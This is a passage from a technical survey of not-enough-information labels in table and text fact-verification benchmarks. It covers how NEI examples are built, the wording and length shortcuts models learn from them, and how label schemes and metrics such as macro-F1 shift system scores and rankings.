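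Treating a missing triple as refutation is easiest to defend for one-hop claims in which a new object replaces the recorded one. The defence is weaker for changed relations and weakest for existence claims, where the graph contains no competing fact. It also depends on the claims having been made by swapping a distant entity into a DBpedia sentence. Outside the benchmark, people instead ask about facts that nobody has entered yet, and a model that has learned FactKG's conventions will tend to label claims about them refuted.

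A graph could support three labels more reliably if it recorded where it is complete. Razniewski and colleagues give examples of such records, including a note on the film site IMDb that a cast list is complete. With that note, a claim that an actor appeared in the film is refuted if the actor isn't listed. Similarly, if the graph's list of people Marie Curie advised is complete and omits Louis de Broglie, the claim that she advised him is refuted. A known total can also show that a list is incomplete. If Curie is known to have held three citizenships and the graph lists only Poland, a claim that she was French should be labeled NEI, not refuted.

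## How not-enough-information examples are made and what models learn from them

Workers can easily write supported and refuted claims by restating or changing what a table cell says. Not-enough-information (NEI) claims, which the table neither supports nor refutes, take more planning. Dataset builders and teams training models produce them in several ways, each of which leaves patterns that a model can learn. The model can then score well on NEI claims without checking whether the evidence is enough to decide them.

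### Ways to make an NEI example

Each method in the table works on the bridge table from the start of the report.

| Method | Example | What a model could learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes an open claim | "Harbour was designed by a woman" | some topics and wordings mean NEI |
| A language model writes one | "If the town had closed Mill in 2000, it would have built a fourth bridge" | "if" and "would" mean NEI |
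| Borrow a claim from another table | "Phillip Burton won re-election" | claim and table share no words |
| Delete a column | "North is longer than Mill", without the lengths | no column heading fits the claim |
| Delete a sentence or a whole table | "The town's newest bridge has a cycle lane", with the table but without the sentence about Harbour's cycle lane | the evidence is short, or all of one kind |
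| Keep the results of a failed search | "Mill opened in 1958", with a table of another town's bridges | the names in the claim are missing |
| Insert a placeholder | any claim, with "no evidence" in place of the table | the placeholder means NEI |

People wrote the NEI claims in InfoTabS, while GPT-5 wrote those in ClaimDB, producing three kinds for each database. For a database of Californian schools, one claim was about homeschooling, which the database doesn't cover. A counterfactual claim was about what would have happened if the town of Pinecrest had opened a new campus, and a subjective claim was about which town has the most nurturing schools.

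None of these methods reliably produces a claim like "Harbour is longer than North" that can't be checked because a single cell is blank. In a hard NEI example like this, the evidence is related to the claim but doesn't settle it. Blanking single cells could produce such examples, but a model might then learn that a blank cell means NEI, even when the claim doesn't depend on that cell.

### Clues in the wording of claims

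The claim-only baseline, which hides the evidence from the model, shows how much the wording gives away.

| Dataset | Labels | Majority baseline (%) | Claim-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 3 | 33 | 62 |
| InfoTabS, α1 test set | 3 | 33 | 63 |
| FEVEROUS | 3 | 56 | 58 |
| ClaimDB | 3 | 33 | 37 |
| FactKG | 2 | 51 | 65 |
| TabFact | 2 | about 50 | 51 |

InfoTabS does badly here because models can score well on it without the right table. Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on claims paired with randomly swapped tables, keeping the original labels. It reached 65.1 per cent on α1, compared with 75.1 per cent for their best model with the right tables. A model can therefore get 32 of the 42 points between chance and 75.1 per cent without the right table. Gupta and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing new results with the swapped-table score instead of with chance.

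When Gupta and colleagues replaced a supported claim's table with a random one, they kept the label "supported" because they were looking for bias. Teams working on SEM-TAB-FACTS made the same kind of pair but labelled it NEI.

FEVEROUS seems to have far fewer wording cues that give away the verdict. Aly and colleagues tracked which words went with which verdict while they collected the data and found no strong association. BERT, given only the claims, scored just two points above the majority baseline. But that score is weak evidence about NEI, which makes up only 5 per cent of the dataset. A model that identified every NEI claim from its wording and answered "supported" to everything else would score only about 61 per cent. The claim-only model's F1 on NEI would be a better check, but Aly and colleagues don't report it.

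The ClaimDB figure is hard to compare with the others because GPT-5-mini was not trained on labelled claims, so it had no chance to learn which wordings go with which label. It had to label the claims from its own knowledge, to test whether it had memorised the data. A model in that position may also answer NEI, correctly, because it has no evidence. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, answered NEI almost every time in a similar test by Qiu and colleagues. Always answering NEI scores 33 per cent on a balanced three-way test set.

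ClaimDB's NEI claims likely contain clues to their label. ClaimDB found that many of them were "very obvious to classify" because GPT-5 had written about things far removed from the contents of the database. It therefore scored each claim by its similarity in meaning to the question and answer that it came from. One claim about crime in central Chicago was that the district's police commander has a law degree from an Illinois university. Another was that crimes there disproportionately involve tourists. The second scored higher and is the better test, since someone would have to look at the database to find out whether it records anything about victims.

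For the test sets, the creators took out-of-schema and counterfactual claims only from the top quarter of these scores. They also had other language models check whether NEI claims used terms from the database's structure, which would reveal the label, and 11 per cent did. These filters address topic and vocabulary but not grammar. Counterfactual and subjective claims make up two thirds of the NEI claims in the test sets, and a model can probably recognise many of them from an "if" or an adjective such as "nurturing".

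### The InfoTabS adversarial set

Gupta and colleagues changed about two words in each claim in the α2 test set to switch its label between supported and refuted. They did this to catch models that rely on wording. For example, "Album X was released in the 21st century" might become "Album X was released before the 21st century". A model that has learned which phrases usually go with which label will often get the changed claims wrong.

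They left the neutral claims as they were. The F1 scores of their RoBERTa-large model, which read each table as a list of keys and values, show the effect:

| Test set | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1, similar to the training data | 76.4 | 73.1 | 80.3 |
| α2, supported and refuted claims reversed | 55.3 | 64.4 | 80.8 |
| α3, new topics | 65.9 | 63.6 | 67.3 |

On α2, the score for supported claims falls by 21 points and the score for refuted claims by 9, while the score for NEI hardly moves. The model may be recognising NEI claims by their wording, which is of the same kind in α2, so the stable score doesn't show that it understands NEI better than the other labels. Gupta and colleagues say that NEI claims are easier because they tend to be subjective or about things outside the table. On α3, where the topics are new, the NEI score drops by 13 points.

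The drop on α3 doesn't prove that the model was relying on the claims' wording, because the tables in α3 are also longer and on unfamiliar subjects. A fairer test would alter the neutral examples too. It may be easier to alter the table than the claim, since a small change in wording rarely turns a claim the table can't decide into one it can. For instance, if someone filled in Harbour's length, a model that relies on the claim's wording would still answer NEI to "Harbour is longer than North".

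### Borrowed claims and deleted columns

The SEM-TAB-FACTS training data has no unknown claims, so every team that wanted to predict that label had to find or make its own examples. For the baseline, Wang and colleagues added random statements from other tables and retrained Table-BERT. Its three-way F1 rose from 45.6 to 48.3 on a scale of 100, but its F1 on the supported and refuted claims alone fell from 56.8 to 53.0.

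A borrowed claim usually has nothing to do with the table, so the easiest way for a model to recognise one is to check whether it shares words with the table. The real unknown claims in the test set often share words with their tables, and Wang and colleagues found that these were among the claims systems most often got wrong. On average, the competing systems labelled 72 of the 131 unknown claims as supported and only 43 as unknown.

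Müller, Eisenschlos and Krichene (2021), in *TAPAS at SemEval-2021 Task 9*, tried to make harder examples by deleting columns. TAPAS is a version of BERT adapted to tables. Their method had four steps:

1. Train five TAPAS models to label claims and mark the cells that serve as evidence, using the automatically generated claims, for which the evidence cells are known.
2. Run the models on the 4,506 crowd-written claims and keep those that most of the models label correctly.
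3. Find the columns in which most of the models mark at least one cell.
4. Delete one of those columns, though never the first, which often holds the names of the rows, and label the result neutral.

This gave 651 examples, some of which must have the wrong label. On the development set, 13 per cent of the columns that the models picked contained no evidence, and deleting such a column does not change the correct label. If the rate was the same in training, about 85 of the 651 claims were still supported or refuted. Müller and colleagues also point out that a refuted claim may stay refuted even after a column with evidence is deleted. For example, if the column of opening years is deleted, the lengths still refute the claim that Mill opened in 1958 and is longer than North.

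They then trained one model to separate neutral claims from the rest and another to separate supported claims from refuted ones. Half of the neutral training examples were borrowed claims, and the other half came from the 651, each used about three and a half times on average. The table compares the ways of making neutral examples.

| Neutral examples used in training | Three-way F1, test set |
|---|---|
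| none, so the system never answers neutral | 60.5 |
| deleted columns only | 61.7 |
| borrowed claims only | 67.1 |
| both | 68.0 |

The harder examples helped less than the easy ones, perhaps because there were so few of them or because of the wrong labels. Some of the real unknown claims are also unrelated to their tables, and borrowed claims are useful training examples for those.

Even with both kinds, the system found only 35 of the 93 neutral claims in the development set, a recall of 37.6 per cent. It missed "The lowest Factor 8 is 0.027", for example, for a table with columns for Factors 1 to 5. Deleting a column creates the same situation, in which a claim is about a column that isn't there. The model evidently hadn't learned even that shortcut well, perhaps because "Factor" matched five headings.

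### FEVEROUS and deleted evidence

FEVEROUS has NEI claims in its training data, but only 2,241, or 3 per cent. To get more, Aly and colleagues took claims whose evidence included both sentences and table cells and removed either a sentence or a whole table. They then tested a RoBERTa model on the development set, giving it the annotated evidence so that search errors would not affect the results.

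| Training | Supported F1 | Refuted F1 | NEI F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS only | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| with earlier training on inference datasets | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| with that and the extra NEI examples | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

The extra examples raise the NEI score from 0.09 to 0.34 and macro-F1 from 0.62 to 0.70. The whole gain in macro-F1 comes from NEI, since the other two scores each fall by 0.01.

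The published results contain two inconsistencies. According to the text, the model doesn't recognise any NEI claims correctly without the extra examples, which would give an F1 of zero. The reported F1 is 0.09, which requires at least 22 correct answers on the 501 NEI claims in the development set. The reported macro-F1 of 0.53 is also too low, because the three scores beside it average 0.60. Neither problem affects the comparison between 0.09 and 0.34, and the conclusion that the model barely recognised NEI claims without the extra examples is sound.

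An F1 of 0.34 is still poor for a model that is given the annotated evidence. One likely reason is that the artificial examples differ from the real ones. A real NEI claim comes with the most relevant material an annotator could find, whereas an artificial one comes with the evidence for a settled claim with a piece removed. Its evidence will tend to be shorter, and if the removed piece was the only table, it will consist of sentences alone. Some of the artificial labels may also be wrong, because removing an unnecessary piece of evidence doesn't make a claim NEI. When two annotators worked on the same claim, one annotator's evidence was a proper subset of the other's 27 per cent of the time, which suggests that the larger set often contained something unnecessary.

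*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, by Atanasova and colleagues, removed information from evidence to test whether models would notice. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that this depended on what was missing. It also reports that no system in the second shared task on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims from journalists' fact-checks, scored above 0.1 on the labels for insufficient and conflicting evidence.

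### What a failed search leaves behind

In practice, evidence is often insufficient because a search failed. In *Joint Verification and Reranking for Open Fact Checking Over Tables*, Schlichtkrull, Karpukhin and colleagues (2020) made their system find the table for each TabFact claim among all 16,573 tables. Their search matched names in the claim against table cells. On the validation set, it ranked the right table first for 69.6 per cent of claims and in the top five for 82.3 per cent, so for more than one claim in six the top five did not include the right table.

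One version of the model was trained to label the right table "true" or "false" and every other table "irrelevant". A search counted as successful if the lowest probability of "irrelevant" among the tables was low enough. Another version chose the table and the verdict together. Its set of tables always included the right one during training, so it never trained on a failed search, and its uncertainty about which table to choose had to be used as a sign of failure.

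The version with the "irrelevant" label was better at detecting failed searches, but the version without it gave more accurate verdicts (75.1 per cent against 73.7 when both had five tables). A developer who measured only TabFact accuracy would therefore choose the model that is worse at detecting missing evidence.

"Irrelevant" means that the claim's writer was looking at a different table, which isn't quite the same as NEI. If a table of all the bridges in the county also gave 1958 for Mill, it would support the claim, but the training label would still be "irrelevant". Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked how much this matters by removing the right table and giving the model the best of the others. Accuracy was 56.2 per cent, not far above the 53.1 per cent with a random table, so the other tables seldom settled the claim.

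With five good but wrong tables, the model's accuracy rose to 59.4 per cent. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that it sometimes relied on patterns across tables. For example, a team that lost in three tables was more likely to have lost in a fourth that the search had missed. Guessing from such a pattern is reasonable when the only choices are true and false, but under a three-way scheme the answer should be NEI, because the tables only make the claim more probable. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that these guesses can raise average accuracy while producing biased verdicts in individual cases.

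### NEI-CAP: changing only the NEI evidence

The studies so far differ in their data and models as well as in how they make NEI examples, so they can't show how much the method itself matters. Qiu and colleagues designed a procedure called NEI-CAP to isolate it. They add two items to each example, so that $(c, E, y)$ becomes

$$x = (c, E, y, z, g)$$

where $z$ is the construction family, meaning the method that produced the NEI evidence, and $g$ is a group number that keeps all versions of a claim on the same side of the split between training and test data. The model sees neither.

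Most of the experiments use SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims to be checked against the abstracts of papers. The five main families are:

| Family | Evidence given with an NEI claim |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | a fixed marker for "no evidence" |
| Position-biased | sentences from predictable places in a document that don't settle the claim |
| Random irrelevant | text about something else |
| BM25 near-miss | text that a keyword search ranks highly but that doesn't settle the claim |
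| Cited non-rationale | text from a paper cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it |

The last two are meant to be hard not-enough-information (NEI) examples. Three smaller families serve as extra checks. One uses other sentences from the document that contains the real evidence, one pairs the same claim with sufficient and insufficient evidence, and one removes a fact from a chain of facts.

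Every version of the test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, and only the evidence for the NEI examples changes. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a 2021 relative of BERT, on each family and tested it on all five. The table shows the F1 for NEI, except in the last column, which shows recall on 54 hard examples that people had checked.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | BM25 | Cited | Checked by people (recall) |
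|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 |

A model trained on placeholder NEI examples scores 1.000 on placeholders but 0.000 on both kinds of hard NEI and on random text, so it labels claims as supported or refuted even when the passage is about something else. These scores were the same in all five training runs for each of DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT. A model trained on random text can detect a change of topic but still finds only about a fifth of the checked hard examples.

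The placeholder model probably does so well on position-biased evidence, which is real text, because that evidence is short. Averages published by Qiu and colleagues imply that position-biased NEI evidence is about 22 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while evidence for supported and refuted claims is about 265. The model may have learned that short evidence means NEI. This rule would also explain its recall of 0.898 on hard examples that come from the same document as the real evidence and average 24 tokens. It found none of the checked BM25 and cited examples, a kind that averages 217 tokens. Not every model learned the rule, since SciBERT, trained in the same way, found none of the short hard examples.

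Qiu and colleagues describe the failures on the 54 checked examples as high-confidence misclassification. That description fits the placeholder model's rejection of NEI, to which it gave an average probability of 1.3 per cent, but it fits the model's choice of "supported" less well. The model chose "supported" for 87 per cent of the examples, but the average probability it gave that label across all the examples was only 54 per cent. Even if all of that probability fell on the examples it labelled "supported", the average for those would be 62 per cent, and users who see only the label can't see that uncertainty.

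### How people checked the hard examples

A keyword search can turn up text that does settle the claim, so automatically made hard examples need checking. Two annotators checked 250 of them and agreed on the label for 94.4 per cent, with a kappa of 0.73. They found that 27 (10.8 per cent) were not NEI, split almost evenly between supported and refuted. Of the remaining 223, 195 were hard, and 54 of those came from claims that were not in the models' training data.

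The annotators agreed much less on why the evidence was insufficient, for instance whether it covered part of the claim or only the general topic. They gave the same reason 55 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. The 54 examples can therefore show that one kind of training works far better than another, but not which kinds of missing information a model overlooks. The placeholder model identified none of the 54, which is enough to put its true recall below about 7 per cent.

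A model can get high recall on a set of only NEI examples by always answering NEI, so high recall there proves little by itself. The 114 paired examples guard against this by presenting each claim once with sufficient evidence and once with insufficient evidence. RoBERTa trained on position-biased evidence recognised every insufficient case but got only 1 per cent of the sufficient ones right.

### Mixing the families

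Real benchmarks may contain several kinds of NEI, so Qiu and colleagues also trained DeBERTa on mixtures.

| Training mixture | BM25 F1 | Cited F1 | Recall on checked hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| three easy families | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
| two hard families | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| all five | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

Training on three easy families together works no better than training on random text alone, so variety doesn't help if every family has a shortcut. Training on all five families works best, even on hard examples, but F1 is still about 0.10 lower on the hard families than on the easy ones. The five-family mixture may beat the mixture of the two hard families because it has more data, since the mixtures combine the separate training sets. When Qiu and colleagues kept the amount of data equal in their next experiment, the lead on hard NEI disappeared.

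That experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Each version of the set had the same 831 examples, and only the evidence for the 294 NEI claims differed.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Placeholder NEI F1 | Hard NEI F1 | Recall on checked hard examples | Refuted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
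| placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| hard families | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| all five families | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

The original model handled hard NEI claims well, partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45 per cent of claims when the correct share was 34.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on placeholders nearly eliminated its ability to recognise these claims. This is the paper's most practical result, because people often fine-tune a capable model on whatever labelled data they have. If that data represents "no evidence" as an empty field, fine-tuning could make the model much worse at the cases that matter while raising its score on their own test set to 100 per cent.

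Fine-tuning on all five families lowered recall on the checked examples from 0.963 to 0.856, but the model became much better at recognising refuted claims and answered NEI for 34.3 per cent of claims, almost exactly the right share. The version with higher recall answered NEI too readily, so recall alone is not enough to compare the two.

### What to report, and what carries over to tables

Qiu and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes results with an NEI label should report:

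1. the construction family of each NEI example;
2. surface clues, such as length and word overlap, for each label and family;
3. which hard examples people have checked, with error margins if there are few;
4. scores for each family and for the worst one, next to the overall score;
5. how often the system wrongly answers "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient;
6. the model and how it was trained.

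They also ask for at least one easy family, as a control, and one hard family that people have checked. The table datasets don't fully meet this standard. ClaimDB comes closest, since it gives the type of each NEI claim and releases the similarity scores. SEM-TAB-FACTS has hand-labelled test examples, but its training data has no NEI examples, so each team had to make its own. Teams that took claims from other tables trained on something like the random family but were tested partly on hard NEI.

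The poor recall of Müller and colleagues' system fits what NEI-CAP would predict, but that is an inference. Qiu and colleagues used only text evidence and ran their full set of experiments only on SciFact. They repeated the placeholder test on FEVER and on HoVer, a dataset whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and again saw a fall from 1.000 to 0.000. Nobody checked the hard examples in those two datasets, and the FEVER models were simple word-counting classifiers. The fine-tuning result comes from one model. They had planned to include Llama 3.1 8B but dropped it because its answers changed too much when they reordered the labels.

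Tables may make some shortcuts easier and others harder. Deleting a column shortens the evidence, as deleting a sentence does, but column headings also let a model tell that a whole property is absent without relying on a shortcut. One could test this by pairing a single claim, such as "North is longer than Mill", with the full table, the table with North's length blank, the table without the length column, a table of another town's bridges, and an empty placeholder. The correct label is "supported" for the full table and NEI for the other four, and a model that reads the evidence should get all five right.

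## How the label scheme and the metric change a model's score

A system can give the same answers and get different scores, depending on which claims count, which labels it may use and how the metric weights them. SEM-TAB-FACTS is the best example because Wang and colleagues scored every system in their 2021 competition with and without the unknown claims.

### Two scores for the same answers

The three-way score covers all 653 test claims. The two-way score leaves out the 131 whose gold label is unknown. A system may still answer "unknown" for the remaining 522, but each such answer counts as an error. Both scores are micro-F1, computed for each table and then averaged over the tables, so they differ slightly from plain accuracy.

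Wang and colleagues published an average confusion matrix for the official entries:

| Gold label | System: supported | System: refuted | System: unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 226 | 46 | 2 | 274 |
| Refuted | 81 | 164 | 3 | 248 |
| Unknown | 72 | 16 | 43 | 131 |

With all three labels, the average system gets (226 + 164 + 43) / 653 right, or 66 per cent. Without the unknown claims, it gets (226 + 164) / 522 right, or 75 per cent. The score is nine points lower with the unknown claims because systems got about two thirds of them wrong (bottom row). Systems answered "unknown" to 7 per cent of the test claims, although 20 per cent were unknown. They were usually right when they gave that answer.

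Varma, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *AttesTable at SemEval-2021 Task 9*, report that many of the unknown claims their system labelled supported shared words with the table. As an example of this overlap, they give the claim "A total of 10L of silage, straw, peat or combo was distributed", whose table lists weekly orders of straw, silage and peat but no quantities. They attribute the errors to their training data, in which all the unknown claims were borrowed from other tables. The system was 93 per cent accurate on validation data made the same way and consisting mostly of template-generated claims, but its three-way score on the real test set was 65.6.

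A simple equation connects the two official scores. If $U$ is the percentage of unknown claims that a system recognises, then

$$\text{three-way} \approx 0.80 \times \text{two-way} + 0.20 \times U$$

where 0.80 and 0.20 are the shares of settled and unknown claims in the test set. The equation would be exact for plain accuracy. A system that never answers "unknown" has a $U$ of zero, so its three-way score is about four fifths of its two-way score. The equation also makes it possible to estimate $U$ for every team on the leaderboard.

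### How the ranking changes

The table shows ten of the fourteen official teams, with their rank on each score in brackets.

| Team | Three-way | Two-way | Unknown claims recognised (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| King001 | 84.48 (1) | 88.74 (1) | 68% |
| THiFly_Queen | 83.76 (2) | 84.55 (4) | 81% |
| RyanStark | 81.51 (3) | 87.22 (2) | 59% |
| sattiy | 77.32 (4) | 84.96 (3) | 47% |
| BreakingBERT@IITK | 69.31 (5) | 76.81 (5) | 39% |
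| Volta | 67.34 (6) | 72.89 (8) | 45% |
| TAPAS | 66.81 (7) | 73.13 (7) | 42% |
| AttesTable | 65.59 (8) | 71.72 (11) | 41% |
| Yaoxu | 60.76 (9) | 75.80 (6) | 1% |
| KaushikAcharya | 36.23 (14) | 23.08 (14) | 89% |

RyanStark overtakes THiFly_Queen on the two-way score because it was better at separating supported from refuted claims, though THiFly_Queen was better at recognising when a table did not give enough information. Yaoxu rises from ninth place to sixth. Its system almost certainly never used the "unknown" label, because its estimate of 1 per cent matches the equation's result for the majority baseline, which never answers "unknown". The four teams missing from the table, with estimates of 1 or 2 per cent, almost certainly never used the label either. AttesTable, which did try to recognise unknown claims, drops from eighth to eleventh, behind two of those four.

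KaushikAcharya is the only team that scored lower on the two-way measure than on the three-way one. *KaushikAcharya at SemEval-2021 Task 9* (Acharya, 2021) describes a system that uses hand-written rules to match a claim to an operation, such as finding the highest value in a column, and then runs the operation on the table. If no rule matches, the system answers "unknown", so this label often means that it couldn't interpret the claim, whatever the table contains. In a later version, which scored 40.4 two-way and 49.1 three-way, 378 of the 653 answers were "unknown". This version recognised 113 of the 131 unknown claims, or 86 per cent, compared with the equation's estimate of 84 per cent.

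(The average confusion matrix must leave this team out. It has only five needless "unknown" answers per system, and Acharya's later version alone gave 265. The other thirteen teams' scores average 66.4 and 74.8, which fits the matrix.)

Müller and colleagues ran their system with and without its neutral detector, which isolates the detector's effect better than comparing teams whose models and data differ. The detector added seven points to the median three-way score but lowered the two-way score from 75.3 to 73.7. The two-way score leaves out claims whose correct label is neutral, so every "neutral" answer on the remaining claims is an error and the detector could not have raised the score. With the detector, the system lost about eight correct verdicts on those claims and gained about 54 correct neutral answers.

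How a team combines its models can have the same effect. In *THiFly Queens at SemEval-2021 Task 9*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used eight models to pick out unknown claims and nine more to label the rest. Replacing the tuned weights of the first eight with a simple average raised the two-way test score from 84.55 to 85.41 but lowered the three-way score from 83.76 to 81.58. By the equation above, the share of unknown claims recognised fell from 81 to 66 per cent.

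The two-way score therefore reflects both how well a system separates supported from refuted claims and how rarely it answers "unknown". The organisers could have removed the second effect by requiring every system to give its best guess between supported and refuted on the 522 settled claims.

### The FEVEROUS score

In FEVEROUS, a system also has to find the evidence. Aly and colleagues give a claim one point if the label is right and the retrieved evidence contains at least one complete set of gold evidence, and no points otherwise:

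$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ and } E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathbb{E} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the gold label, $\hat{y}$ the predicted label, $\mathbb{E}$ the collection of gold evidence sets and $\hat{E}$ the evidence that the system returns. The system may return up to five sentences and 25 table cells. Irrelevant extras within those limits don't lower the score, because the annotators probably missed some good evidence and a penalty could fall on it.

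The condition also applies to NEI claims, which have gold evidence too, so a system that answered NEI every time without retrieving anything would score zero on FEVEROUS. FEVER required no evidence for an NEI answer. According to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the FEVER test set had 6,666 claims with each label, so the same system would score 33.3 per cent there, slightly more than the 31.87 per cent of the first FEVER system.

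Early FEVEROUS scores depended more on retrieval than on labels. Aly and colleagues' baseline found a complete evidence set for 29 per cent of the claims, so it could score at most 0.29. It scored 0.19 on the development set and 0.18 on the test set.

*Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning for Fact Checking over Texts and Tables* (2024) shows that weaker retrieval can lower the FEVEROUS score much more than label accuracy. Its system, HeterFC, had a label accuracy of 73.5 per cent and a FEVEROUS score of 37.1 on the development set. With the weaker retrieval method of Aly and colleagues, the score fell by 13 points and accuracy by less than four. Even with the better method, about half of HeterFC's correct labels came without a complete gold evidence set. Some of those labels may rest on good evidence that the annotators missed. Others are probably guesses, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how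 many.

### Ceilings on the development and test sets

NEI claims make up 3 per cent of the FEVEROUS training set, 6 per cent of the development set and 19 per cent of the test set. Aly and colleagues had few NEI claims and put a disproportionate number in the test set to keep its labels roughly balanced. These different shares change what a system can score if it never answers NEI. The table gives the best possible results for such a system, assuming it labels every supported and refuted claim correctly and calls every NEI claim supported.

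| Split | Supported / refuted / NEI | Accuracy ceiling | Weighted F1 ceiling | Macro-F1 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3,908 / 3,481 / 501 | 93.7% | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Test | 3,372 / 2,973 / 1,500 | 80.9% | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A system that never predicts NEI has the same ceiling on its FEVEROUS score as on its accuracy, even with perfect retrieval. That ceiling is 13 points lower on the test set than on the other split, so the system will score much lower on the test set even if it judges the remaining claims equally well.

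Published results fit this pattern. HeterFC's label accuracy falls from 73.5 per cent on the development set to 63.3 on the test set, and the six systems compared with it lose between 9 and 10.5 points. If a system never answers NEI and is equally good at the other two labels on both splits, its accuracy should be multiplied by 80.9 / 93.7, the ratio of the test set's share of non-NEI claims to the development set's, which takes 73.5 down to 63.5. This prediction is within 1.2 points of the reported figure for all seven systems, so the drop need not mean that they had adapted too closely to the development set. The close match is strong circumstantial evidence that the systems seldom recognised NEI, though a system that recognised some NEI claims and did worse on the other labels could produce the same totals.

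HeterFC's FEVEROUS score falls from 37.1 to 34.8, but the change in labels alone would lower it further, to about 32. The supported and refuted claims in the test set may have evidence that is easier to retrieve, or the systems may have got some NEI claims right. We would need results for each label to tell which explanation is correct.

Such results would also let readers convert accuracy from one split to another. Accuracy is the average of the recalls for the three labels, weighted by how common each label is:

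$$\text{accuracy} = \pi_S R_S + \pi_R R_R + \pi_N R_N$$

where $\pi$ is a label's share of the claims and $R$ its recall. (The SEM-TAB-FACTS equation above is a special case.) A system that recognises 80 per cent of supported claims, 80 per cent of refuted ones and 20 per cent of NEI would be 76 per cent accurate on the development set and 69 per cent on the test set. The conversion assumes that claims with a given label are equally hard in both splits.

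The FEVEROUS test labels aren't public, so many researchers use the development set instead. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) does so, and keeps only claims that need sentences as evidence. *TabVer* (2024) instead keeps 2,011 claims whose evidence consists entirely of table cells. Of these, 35 per cent are supported, 61.7 per cent refuted and 3.2 per cent NEI, so always answering "refuted" would be right for about 62 per cent of them, compared with 44 per cent of the whole development set. Results on FEVEROUS are comparable only if they use the same split and the same selection of claims.

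### Accuracy, weighted F1 and macro-F1 when NEI is rare

The choice of metric matters most when one label is rare. The table compares three invented systems on a test set of 1,000 claims, of which 500 are supported, 440 are refuted and 60 are NEI, roughly the mix in the FEVEROUS development set. Each cell in the middle columns shows how many times the system answered supported, refuted and NEI, in that order.

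| System | Gold supported | Gold refuted | Gold NEI | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers NEI | 450 / 50 / 0 | 44 / 396 / 0 | 40 / 20 / 0 | **84.6%** | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Cautious | 425 / 40 / 35 | 35 / 370 / 35 | 15 / 9 / 36 | 83.1% | **0.84** | **0.72** |
| Very cautious | 350 / 20 / 130 | 20 / 300 / 120 | 3 / 2 / 55 | 70.5% | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The three metrics rank the systems in three different orders. The system that never answers NEI has the highest accuracy, because the cautious system gets 36 more NEI claims right but 51 fewer of the others. Weighted F1 is slightly higher for the cautious system, whose "supported" answers contain fewer mistakes. The cautious system leads by a wide margin on macro-F1, and even the very cautious system scores higher than the one that never answers NEI, although it gets 141 fewer claims right.

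Accuracy and weighted F1 give a developer little reason to work on a rare label. In StructFact, where NEI makes up 3 per cent of the claims, a system that never predicts NEI loses at most three points of accuracy. A system can't score well on macro-F1 without recognising NEI.

The drawback of macro-F1 is that a few claims can change it substantially. The *TabVer* subset contains about 64 NEI claims. Suppose a system answers NEI 40 times there and is right 20 times. Getting one more NEI claim right would raise macro-F1 by about half a point and accuracy by a twentieth of a point. FEVEROUS annotators also agreed least on NEI, so its gold labels are the least reliable, yet macro-F1 gives them a third of its weight.

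Macro-F1 and weighted F1 are both valid metrics, but neither can replace the F1 of each label. A reader can calculate macro-F1 from the per-label scores, and weighted F1 if the label counts are also known, but can't recover the per-label scores from either average. A macro-F1 of 0.60 could belong to a system that scores 0.90 on two labels and zero on NEI, or to one that scores 0.60 on all three.

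### Dropping the third label

Some researchers remove the NEI claims from a three-way dataset before testing. In *Rethinking with Retrieval*, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) tested GPT-3 on the InfoTabS development set. Their method had the model write several chains of reasoning and chose the answer that best agreed with facts retrieved from outside sources. They left out the neutral claims because some of their prompts included worked examples of such reasoning, which were "tricky" to write for those claims. That left 1,200 of the 1,800 claims, half supported and half refuted.

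GPT-3 got 82.0 per cent of these right with a plain prompt and 84.8 per cent with the new method. The comparison between the two is fair, since both faced the same claims, and it comes to 34 claims. But it would be a mistake to set 84.8 beside the human accuracy of 79.8 per cent on the same development set and conclude that GPT-3 did better. The people had three labels to choose from. One crude correction is to measure how far each score lies along the way from guessing to perfection:

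$$\frac{84.8 - 50}{100 - 50} \approx 0.70 \qquad\qquad \frac{79.8 - 33.3}{100 - 33.3} \approx 0.70$$

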